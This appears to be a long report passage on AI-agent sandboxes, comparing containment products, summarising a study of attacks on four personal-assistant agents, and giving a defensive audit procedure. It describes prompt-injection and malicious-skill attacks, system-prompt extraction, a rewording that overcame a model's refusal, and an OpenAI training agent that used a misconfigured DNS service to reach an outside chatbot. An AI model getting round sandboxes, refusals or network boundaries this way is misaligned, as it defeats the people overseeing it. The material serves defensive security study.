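Manadhata and colleagues compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They gave root's rights a damage value of 5 and an ordinary user's rights a value of 3. They set the effort of reaching a method at 1 without logging in and 3 as a logged-in user. For methods, channels and data, Courier scored ⟨522.00, 2.25, 72.13⟩ and Cyrus ⟨383.60, 3.25, 66.50⟩. The terms they print for Courier's methods add up to 473.67, not 522.00, but Cyrus still scores lower on methods. Cyrus was less exposed through its methods and data, and Courier through its channels. They left it to the owner to decide which of the three mattered most, so even their method doesn't produce a single number.

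The weights are also subjective, and the choice of weights can change which system scores higher. In a comparison of two file-transfer servers, one set of weights gave Wu-FTPD 444.6 for its methods and ProFTPD 349.7. When the researchers widened the gaps between privilege levels and narrowed those between access levels, ProFTPD scored higher, at 1,785.3 to 1,672.1.

### A sandbox that adds one service and one port

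Suppose a sandbox adds a background service with root privileges. Ten of the service's functions handle outside data, and any logged-in user can call them through one loopback port. The service also has a settings file that everyone can read but only root can change.

With the mail-server weights, the ten methods contribute 10 × 5/3 = 16.67. The port contributes 1/4 = 0.25, because the researchers assigned an effort value of 4 to local access to a channel. They counted reading and writing a file separately, so the settings file contributes 1/1 + 1/5 = 1.20. The table compares this design with two others.

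| Design | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root's rights, local users only | 16.67 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Root's rights, open to the network without a login | 50.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| An ordinary user's rights, local users only | 10.00 | 0.25 | 1.20 |

The metric is useful for comparing designs like these. Opening the service to the network triples the score for methods, while running it with fewer rights lowers the score by 40%.

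The method is less useful for deciding whether to have the sandbox at all, because it assumes a single attacker. If this attacker is a second user, the sandbox can only raise the score, because the score doesn't count the access that the agent loses. The owner could repeat the calculation with the agent as the attacker, but would then have six numbers and no rule for weighing them against each other.

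A service with a lower score can also be more dangerous. If the developer of the root service cut it to two functions, its methods would contribute 3.33, a third of the score for a ten-function service that runs as an ordinary user. But malware running as that user would gain nothing from the ten-function service, and could take over the machine through a flaw in the root service.

The sum doesn't include the value of what an attacker could steal, so a proxy with a hundred API keys scores the same as a proxy with one. It also doesn't measure code quality. Turning off Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces adds no service, port or file, so it would not affect the score unless someone also counted the kernel's own functions.

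### Five code sandboxes compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured several properties of five products and refused to combine them into one score. The products use three kinds of engine to isolate code:

- **Small virtual machines with their own kernels:** arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, e2b uses Firecracker, and microsandbox uses libkrun.
- **A substitute kernel:** gVisor is an ordinary program that handles most of the sandboxed code's system calls (requests to the kernel) itself.
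- **Containers:** Daytona uses runc, and its containers share the host's kernel.

The researchers ran all five on one Linux server with default settings. To measure the host attack surface, they recorded which system calls each engine made while running a shared set of tasks. They also tested whether code inside the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had used. For leakage, they ran 28 probes for facts about the host, such as its memory size and disk serial numbers. For vulnerability history, they counted the CVEs published for each engine in the two years to May 20, 2026. For patch speed, they compared the dates of fixes with the engine version that each product installed.

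| Product | Kinds of system call | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Leaks (of 28) | Engine CVEs | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 | unchanged for at least 471 days |
| e2b | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 | unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 | updated every 1–3 months |
| gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3 | current |
| Daytona | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 | current |

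The order changes from column to column. The engine in arrakis made the fewest kinds of system call, but code inside arrakis could reach the largest number of risky features, including one for running further virtual machines. Code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it. The 11 for microsandbox is also less worrying than the 11 for Daytona, because microsandbox runs code in a virtual machine whose own kernel handles most requests, while code in Daytona uses the host's kernel directly.

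Patch delays came almost entirely from the products. Engine makers usually published a fix on the same day as the advisory, and gVisor's developers had released theirs months earlier. But arrakis stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor through 12 later releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona has the weakest isolation of the five, yet its default installation included every recent runc fix, so an owner who compared only the designs would have missed these differences in patching.

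Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered attacks by code inside the sandbox and excluded attacks on the software that manages it. A product could therefore do well in every column and still have a control port that any local user can open. The figures help an owner judge how well each sandbox would contain an agent, but not what risks the sandbox would add.

### Four agents under attack

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested what containment prevents in practice. They attacked four personal assistants:

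- **OpenClaw** doesn't use a sandbox by default.
- **IronClaw** is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many of its tools in a restricted environment.
- **Nanobot** is a deliberately small agent. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as its documentation recommends.
- **NemoClaw**, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container.

The attacker could send the agent messages or get it to install a malicious skill, but had no direct access to the computer. A skill is an add-on that contains instructions and sometimes programs. The researchers tried each of 16 attacks up to three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They reset the machine before each test and monitored the agent from the kernel, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of its actions.

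The table groups the attacks by the mechanism that should have stopped them and shows how many succeeded.

| Mechanism | Example of an attack | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to tools | download and run a program | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users and skills | read another user's secret | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | steal a password from the home folder | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
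| Network filtering | send a message to a stranger | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected logs | delete log entries | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw and one didn't apply to Nanobot, because they lacked the relevant features.

All five sandboxing attacks worked against OpenClaw, but only 2 of 15 attempts worked against the other three agents. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions for its model. The researchers attribute both successes to minor mistakes and conclude that sandboxing can block all the related attacks when developers implement it correctly.

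NemoClaw is OpenClaw with containment around it, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The container cut successful sandboxing attacks from five to one, but it did nothing to stop the agent from revealing one user's secrets to another, because the agent already had those secrets inside the container.

This study is the main evidence that removing containment would usually weaken security. Without a sandbox, a person who could only send OpenClaw a message could make it hand over passwords or rewrite its own code. But an attacker needs an account on the machine, or code already running there, to exploit most of the flaws that containment has added to personal computers.

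The choice of model weakens this evidence somewhat. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, all five sandboxing attacks failed against OpenClaw even without a sandbox, but the researchers hadn't adapted the attacks to the new model. In another test, a simple rewording overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more careful model may stop crude attacks, but the owner would be relying on it to refuse each time, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox's limits whatever the model does.

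### Why severity scores and flaw counts don't give a net effect

Published flaws are the most visible evidence against containment software. Their CVSS severity scores describe what an attacker could do with each flaw in an unpatched product. The scores don't account for the attacks that the product prevented, and the basic score that most advisories print also leaves out the chance that anyone will exploit the flaw. So the 8.5 for CoworkVMService doesn't show whether Cowork would have been safer without its virtual machine.

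The scores also depend on assumptions about the attacker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one flaw in Cloud Hypervisor scored 7.2 in GitHub's database and 9.1 in the official CVE record. The two ratings differed only in whether the attacker had to be on the machine or could attack over a network. Access that a product grants on purpose, such as the Codex sandbox accounts' access to a developer's documents, normally gets no score.

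Counting flaws has a different problem, which is that people find more of them where they look harder. In the comparative study, libkrun had no published CVEs, but the researchers left it out of the ranking for vulnerability history. They found no published study of its security and no public fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of generated input to make it fail). The lack of CVEs could mean that the code is sound or that nobody has examined it closely.

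Cloud Hypervisor's record shows how much a CVE count can depend on one person's effort. Its first published flaw that could let code escape to the host was found in a manual audit by someone from the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written a fuzzing test for the affected component, but their automated checks only compiled the test and never ran it. Without the audit, Cloud Hypervisor would have had one CVE in the period instead of two.

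Attention from researchers probably explains part of OpenClaw's record too. By late April 2026, five months after its release, it had more than 100 CVEs. Pirch and colleagues blame immature code for many of its weaknesses. But it was also one of the most popular projects on GitHub, which makes it an attractive target for researchers, so a less popular agent with five CVEs might be no safer.

### Sagan's argument about added safeguards

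None of these measurements covers how people behave once they have a sandbox. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, responded that adding security forces may reduce security, and described three ways this could happen.

A common-mode error occurs when an added safeguard creates a way for the whole system to fail. For example, a new guard may help thieves get in. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being such an insider, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% with five guards and 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% with fifty. Privileged software presents a similar problem, because an attacker may need a flaw in only one component to take over the machine.

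In social shirking, each guard is less careful because others are also on duty. The same could happen when a developer weakens an agent's sandbox, relying on the container around it, while the administrator weakens the container, relying on the sandbox.

Overcompensation means people take more risk because they feel protected. A developer might let a contained agent work on unfamiliar code overnight, but would never leave an uncontained one unattended.

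In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. A simulation can show that the reasoning works under certain assumptions, but not how often real guards or developers behave this way.

Sagan's argument is about adding more of a protection that already exists. An agent's first sandbox is often the only technical limit on what the agent can do, so it can add more protection than a fiftieth guard. The argument applies better to an owner who already runs an agent in a separate virtual machine and is considering another privileged service inside it.

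### Fewer approval prompts

Vendors promote modes with fewer approval prompts, such as Claude Code's auto-allow mode, as an advantage of sandboxing. Using one may be a good exchange, although it looks like overcompensation because the user gives up one safeguard after gaining another. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of approval requests and grant overly broad permissions, which malicious skills can exploit. If a developer approves every request without reading it, removing the requests takes away little protection.

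Replacing prompts with a sandbox is a worse exchange for actions that the sandbox permits. An agent can still damage the project folder or send its contents to an allowed website, which a prompt might have prevented. Fewer prompts therefore show that the agent is more convenient, but judging safety requires knowing how many of the missing prompts would have led a user to refuse something harmful.

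People may also give a contained agent more work. If a sandbox prevents a share *r* of the harm per task, total harm rises once the number of tasks grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). With a sandbox that prevents 80% of the harm, total harm would stay the same at five times as many tasks and be 20% higher at six times as many. In the second case, the developer would also get six times as much work done, and each task would still be safer than without the sandbox.

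Prasakis's informal survey concentrated on what made sandboxes hard to use, so it doesn't settle whether people behave this way. Of the respondents who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. For many of them, the alternative to a sandbox may be an uncontained agent that nobody watches closely.

### What would show a net loss

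The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that gave a sandbox to a random half of a large group of developers. The researchers would have to record harm from every source, including colleagues and malware that used the sandbox's own components, and track how much work each developer gave the agent and which protections the developer turned off. The sandbox would have caused a net loss if the developers who received it suffered more total damage than the other half.

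A trial comparing developers with and without a sandbox would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of developers without a sandbox have a serious incident in a year, and the sandbox halves this. With 1,000 developers in each group, researchers would expect about 20 incidents without the sandbox and 10 with it, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. They could get an answer sooner by planting harmless test instructions in both groups' projects and counting how often an agent carried them out, but this would measure only the sandbox's benefit. To measure the exposure it adds, they would also have to test what a second user or a low-trust program could do on the same machines.

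A net loss is easier to identify on a particular machine. On the university server with 200 accounts, turning off Ubuntu's restriction for one researcher's sandbox would probably be a net loss if the agent worked only on public code and could not reach passwords or private files, because the sandbox would then prevent little harm. On a personal laptop full of client documents, turning off the restriction would probably be a net gain, because the agent can reach a great deal and there is no second user.

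## How to audit a containment measure

An owner can find out what one containment measure does to one computer, even though nobody knows how often containment does more harm than good. An auditor compares the computer before and after the measure is applied, works out who gains from each change, and decides what to do about it. The auditor needs permission to test the computer and should preferably use a spare one, because some tests break things on purpose.

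### The procedure

1. Write down what the agent should no longer be able to do.
2. List the other actors: the machine's other users, malware running as each user, low-trust programs, hosts on the local network, and the software's suppliers.
3. Record the state of the machine before installation, after it, while the agent is working, after an update and after removal.
4. For every change, name each actor who gains access, and note whether the gain depends on a defect.
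5. For every component with more rights than its callers, find out who can send it input, how it identifies them, and which of its files an ordinary user can change.
6. Break the containment measure in several ways and check that the agent doesn't gain access as a result.
7. Narrow, replace, accept or reject each change, then compare the machine again.

The auditor's later decisions depend on having the measure's purpose in writing. If a sandbox only has to keep the agent from changing files outside a project and from contacting unapproved websites, the auditor can check each change made for the sandbox against those two aims and remove any that serves neither. The written purpose also makes it easier to notice when removing a risky component has given the agent back an ability the sandbox was meant to block.

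The list of actors should name real people and programs where possible. On a laptop with one account, the auditor can leave out a second user, but should write down the assumption that there is only one account, because it stops being true when someone adds another.

### Five recordings of the machine

| Recording | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Before installation | the starting point, with the agent running uncontained |
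| After installation | new accounts, services, permissions and trusted certificates |
| While the agent works | ports, pipes and temporary files that exist only during a session |
| After an update | new channels, wider permissions, old settings still in force |
| After removal | leftover permissions, accounts and relaxed protections |

Operating systems also change on their own, for example when they install updates. Comparing two recordings made an hour apart, before anyone installs the sandbox, shows these background changes.

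An auditor can also take a snapshot too early. Wiesen explains that the Codex setup program grants read permissions in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait. A snapshot taken as soon as Codex becomes usable could therefore miss some of the most important changes. In a guide to Microsoft's Attack Surface Analyzer, Rapid7 (2015) advised users to turn on all of a program's features before taking a snapshot, and to restart the computer or run the program if its setup required this. The guide covers an old version of the tool, but the advice suits agent sandboxes because features such as OpenClaw's sandboxed browser add channels only when someone turns them on.

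### What Attack Surface Analyzer can and cannot show

Attack Surface Analyzer, a free tool that Microsoft released in 2012 and later rewrote, automates much of the comparison. The user takes a snapshot of the system, installs the software and takes another snapshot, and the tool lists the differences. It can also apply rules that pick out the differences most worth examining, according to the project's page, Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer*. Most installers need higher privileges, and Microsoft's *Announcing new Attack Surface Analyzer 2.0* (2019) warns that this can lead to unwanted configuration changes. Microsoft's product groups use the same tool to catalogue the changes that new software makes (Microsoft, 2024).

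According to the software company DEV.co, the tool collects data on files, the registry, services, network ports, certificates, firewall rules, cryptographic keys, running processes, the computer's security chip, and COM objects (Windows components that other programs can call). It also records user accounts and file permissions. It should therefore detect most of what the Codex setup program and Cowork's installer leave behind. Microsoft says the best starting point is a clean system with little other software, and that full use of the tool requires administrator rights.

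The same tool runs on Linux and macOS, but some categories, such as the registry, exist only on Windows. DEV.co's list doesn't include the current values of Linux kernel settings, so an auditor should save the output of `sysctl`, which prints them, with each snapshot. On Windows, `icacls` shows whether a folder has a special integrity label.

A snapshot shows what exists but not how it behaves. It could have shown that OpenClaw's browser bridge had opened a port, but not that the bridge accepted commands without a password. It would also have missed the problem with Claude Code's old policy folder on a machine where nobody had created the folder yet.

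Comparing two snapshots also misses anything that appears and disappears between them. The tool has a live monitoring mode that logs every change to the file system while it runs, according to *Attack Surface Analyzer*, a guide by the consultancy Concurrency. This mode could catch a temporary file that other users can read for a few seconds, but a port that opens just as briefly would not appear in a log of file changes.

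The tool also leaves the most important work to a person. It can report that a folder's permissions have changed, but the auditor has to work out that the change lets Ben, who uses the same computer, read Ana's contracts.

### Questions about privileged components

To find out who can send input to a service, an auditor can list its ports, pipes, sockets and settings files, with the permissions on each. The auditor should then sign in as a second, ordinary user and try to connect. This would have raised suspicion about Codex's channel on Windows, which accepted connections from every account.

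The auditor also has to find out how the service identifies the right caller, for example by a session secret or a user ID from the operating system, because listening only on loopback isn't enough.

Files are an easily overlooked source of input. A tracing program, such as Process Monitor on Windows or strace on Linux, shows which files a component opens. The trace should include failed attempts, because a program that looks for a missing settings file may later accept one from an attacker. For each path, the auditor should check who can change the file or any folder above it, since someone who can replace a parent folder can replace everything inside. This check addresses the kind of weakness that CoworkVMService had.

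If the maker doesn't publish the source code, the auditor has to get some of the answers from the maker. An owner has good reason to reject a privileged service if the maker can't explain how the service identifies its callers.

### Failing open

A containment measure fails open if a fault or an unusual setting leaves the agent free to do what the measure should prevent. It fails closed if the fault stops the agent instead.

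In late 2025 Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in sandbox-runtime, its tool for limiting the files and networks that a program can reach. According to the documentation, users could block all network access by leaving the list of allowed domains empty. But GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that versions before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce the network limits if the list was empty. Sandboxed code could then make requests outside the sandbox, so an empty list, which looked like the strictest setting, could give less protection than a list with domains in it.

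INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at only 1.8 (low) under CVSS version 4.0. The flaw weakened the sandbox without adding exposure, but it still matters to anyone who relied on the empty list to keep source code on the machine.

A typical test could have missed this flaw. Someone who allows one site and confirms that the sandbox blocks another will see the filter working. The auditor also has to test extreme settings and missing parts:

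| What the auditor does | Safe result |
|---|---|
| Empties the list of allowed sites | the agent can't connect to any site |
| Stops the proxy | the agent has no other route to the internet |
| Removes a program that the sandbox needs | the agent's commands don't run |
| Removes or damages the policy file | the agent doesn't start, or keeps its required limits |

Some current products fail parts of this test by default. For example, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if a required package is missing, and runs as usual if its policy file is missing. A company that needs these limits should look for a setting that makes them mandatory.

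Failing closed can let another actor stop people's work, for example by corrupting a policy file. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops models on the company's research computers, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI still chose to make this system fail closed, so models also stop if the system itself goes down. This is sensible for models that could do serious harm while nobody can stop them. But anyone able to disable Control Room might also be able to halt much of OpenAI's research, so auditors should check who could disable it.

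### A worked example

Suppose a company writes its own Windows sandbox and tries it on a workstation that Ana and Ben share. Neither is an administrator. Ana uses a coding agent on one project and keeps her API key in her own settings file. Ben sometimes uses the same agent with a different key. The sandbox should stop Ana's agent from changing files outside the project and from contacting sites that aren't on an approved list. An engineer who didn't help write the sandbox audits it.

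The sandbox changes five things:

- **Folder label:** the installer gives the project folder a low integrity label, and the agent runs at low integrity.
- **Service:** a service with SYSTEM rights loads a driver that blocks the agent's direct connections. The service also creates a log folder for each session among the user's own files.
- **Loopback proxy:** a proxy under Ana's account forwards requests to approved sites and adds her API key where necessary. It accepts connections from any local program.
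- **Policy folder:** the harness looks for machine-wide settings in a folder under ProgramData, which the installer doesn't create. These settings can start programs.
- **Kernel setting:** the installer turns off memory integrity because the driver doesn't work with it. Memory integrity is a Windows protection that makes it harder to run malicious code in the kernel, even for an attacker who exploits a faulty driver.

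The service, the driver and the kernel setting appear when the engineer compares the first two snapshots. The proxy's port appears only in the snapshot from a working session. The engineer finds the folder label with icacls, and the policy folder by tracing the files that the harness fails to open.

The table shows what each actor gains. An asterisk marks a gain that also requires a flaw in the service or a driver.

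| Change | Ben | Malware running as Ana | Low-integrity program running as Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder label | – | – | change Ana's source code |
| Service | administrator rights\* | administrator rights\* | – |
| Loopback proxy | send requests with Ana's API key | – | – |
| Policy folder | run programs as Ana | run programs as Ben | – |
| Kernel setting | run code in the kernel\* | run code in the kernel\* | run code in the kernel\* |

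The proxy gives the low-integrity program nothing new, because the program could already read the key in Ana's settings file. A host on the office network gains nothing from any of the five changes, as long as the proxy listens only on loopback.

Next, the engineer tests how the measure handles failure and removal. With an empty list of allowed sites, the proxy correctly refuses every request. But when the engineer stops the service, the driver unloads and the agent can connect directly to any site, so the network limit fails open. The uninstaller deletes the service, but it doesn't remove the low label from the project folder or turn memory integrity back on.

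The engineer reviews the kernel setting first, because two of the other decisions depend on it, and rejects it. The driver's only purpose is to block the agent's direct connections, which Windows Firewall can do if the agent's commands run under a separate account. The company therefore drops the driver, leaves memory integrity on, and creates one sandbox account for each user, with a firewall rule that blocks direct internet connections.

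Without a driver to load, the service only creates log folders. The harness can do that with Ana's own rights, so the company removes the service too. It replaces the low label with a permission that lets only Ana's sandbox account write to the project. It also moves the policy folder to Program Files, where the installer creates it with write access for administrators only.

The proxy stays, but it now requires a secret that changes with each session and that the harness passes only to the agent's commands. Ana also sets a monthly spending limit on her API key, which reduces the damage if the secret leaks.

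These corrections are also changes, so the engineer repeats the comparison. The new sandbox accounts have passwords, and the harness needs the password for Ana's sandbox account to start her agent's commands. The company encrypts that password so that only Ana's own account can decrypt it, which keeps Ben out. But a low-integrity program running as Ana might be able to read the encrypted file and decrypt it. The program could then use the password to start another program under the sandbox account and change the project. Windows can also block programs at lower integrity levels from reading a file if the file's label requires it, so the company labels the password file this way.

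An asterisk in the corrected table marks a gain that requires the attacker to obtain the sandbox account's password or the proxy's secret.

| Component | Ben | Malware running as Ana | Low-integrity program running as Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox account with access to the project | change Ana's source code\* | – | change Ana's source code\* |
| Loopback proxy with a session secret | send requests with Ana's API key\* | – | – |
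| Policy folder in Program Files | – | – | – |
| Firewall rule | – | – | – |

The four gains that didn't depend on a defect are gone, as is the easiest route to administrator rights. The engineer accepts the three remaining gains and records who accepted them and when to review the decision.

The sandbox also contains the agent better than before. Stopping the proxy now leaves the agent offline, because the firewall rule stays in place. The agent's commands can no longer read Ana's other private files, since the sandbox account can access only the project and her development tools. Some of her tools may fail until the company grants the account access to another folder, and each grant needs a row in the table.

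The company could make these corrections because it wrote the sandbox. A customer of a commercial product can often lock a policy folder or decline an optional service, but usually can't replace an integrity label with a different mechanism. The customer then has to accept the change, ask the maker for a better design or use another product. If every option is bad, it may be best not to use an agent for the task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in other countries, suggests considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

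### Repeating the comparison after updates

An audit applies only to the version audited. Suppose three months later, the company adds a status page so Ana can check on her agent from her phone. To support this, a developer changes the proxy to listen on every network interface. A new snapshot immediately shows the change, and the engineer adds a column for hosts on the office network.

Reading release notes can't replace repeating the tests after each update. *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), describes a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox that had existed since October 2025. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026, reportedly without assigning a CVE number or mentioning it in the release notes. A company that installed only updates with a published security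 fix could have kept the vulnerable version. Repeating the tests won't find every such flaw, but it is better than relying on the maker to announce them all.

A full audit of every release would be too much work for products that change several times a week. A company can automate the snapshots and the tests for failing open, then have a person review a release only when it changes a port, account, service or permission.

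### Reports from outside

A maker also needs a way to learn about exposure that its audit missed. Its disclosure policy, which tells researchers what to report and what happens next, should explicitly accept reports of exposure to other users or programs on the same machine. Otherwise, someone may dismiss a report because the attacker already has an account there, even if the containment measure gives that attacker access to another user's files.

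The policy could ask researchers to state what access the attacker had before the attack, what access the attacker gains from it, and whether it works on a machine without the containment measure. These answers would have clarified the dispute over Cowork's virtual machine. A maker that decides a finding isn't a vulnerability can still describe it in the documentation so that companies can take it into account.

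The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI's policy on incidents with its own models is to investigate any failure of its safeguards, even one that did no harm. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement about publishing. The published cases concern what the models did, but these rules are also worth copying for a flaw that lets a colleague misuse a sandbox, since such a flaw may also do no harm before someone finds it.

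### Continual testing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company protects its models from training to release. During research, it combines a sandbox with a virtual machine and a network boundary. According to 日本時事新聞, groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or break through these boundaries. This is a more demanding test than one run before release, because the attacking models improve along with the models the company has to contain.

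OpenAI also monitors the models. On September 20, an agent training on a search task used a badly configured DNS service, which translates website names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers. The delay in stopping the job shows why an audit should also measure how long it takes to stop an agent after an alarm.

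OpenAI tests for escape, and a company could test for the exposure a sandbox adds in a similar way. It would give a tester, or another AI agent, an ordinary account on a copy of the machine. The tester would then try to reach the first user's files or gain administrator rights through the sandbox's services, proxies and policy files. The copy should have no real credentials and no route to real systems, so that a testing agent that exceeds its instructions can't harm anyone.

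### What official guidance covers

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and to have both people and AI systems test the controls before use. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

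None of the agencies' recommendations on technical controls addresses what another user or program gains from a control. For example, the agencies recommend sending an agent's necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, but they don't ask who else could use that gateway. They come closer when they recommend validating and securing monitors, because there they treat a protective component as something that itself needs protection.

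The guidance also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. If Ben used the sandbox's proxy to spend Ana's money, this would be an ordinary security incident but not a control incident. The agencies advise companies to accept reports of control incidents from affected outsiders. A company whose reporting channel covers only control incidents might have no way to receive a report of Ben's case.

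Johnson reports that the agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors and not rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An outside auditor could add questions about other local actors without waiting for new guidance.

In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that organizations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, avoid relying on the model's built-in safety features, and give each agent its own identity. Separate identities make it easier to limit and trace what each agent does, but they also give an auditor more accounts to check, as in the corrected design for Ana and Ben.

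On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defenses against them, and it is accepting comments until December 18. Earlier in the year, it asked whether its existing security frameworks needed additions for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that most respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend those frameworks instead of creating separate rules.

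SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, already tells organizations to analyze the security effects of a change to a system before they make it. To cover added exposure, NIST would only have to specify that installing an agent's sandbox is such a change, and that the analysis must include the machine's other users and programs.
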